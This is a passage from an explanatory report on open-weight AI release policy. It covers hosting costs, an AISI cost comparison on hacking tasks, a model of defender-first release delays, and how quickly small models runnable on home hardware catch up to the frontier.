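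People who can't afford the chips can pay a hosting company a low price to run the model. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. However, users of a hosting service lose some of the freedom from supervision that attracts criminals to open weights, unless the host chooses not to monitor them.

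Commey extends the model to include a wait between the release of weights and their effective use. In this version, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders can put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries. With an AI model as large as Kimi K3, this seems unlikely for a small hospital facing a state agency, though more plausible for a large bank facing a criminal gang.

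Hardware requirements mainly delay people, because smaller models improve too. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16. DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1, so people without a server could run one on the first day. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year, and Toner estimates a couple of years for a high-end gaming chip.

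Someone with a home computer therefore has to wait for the first sufficiently capable model that the computer can run. A rule that covers only very large models, or that exempts small versions as China's draft does, might not delay that model's release. It could still do so if developers rely on large open-weight models to train small ones, since delaying the large models would then delay the small ones. But a developer could also use its own private large model to train a small one, and publish the small one on the original date.
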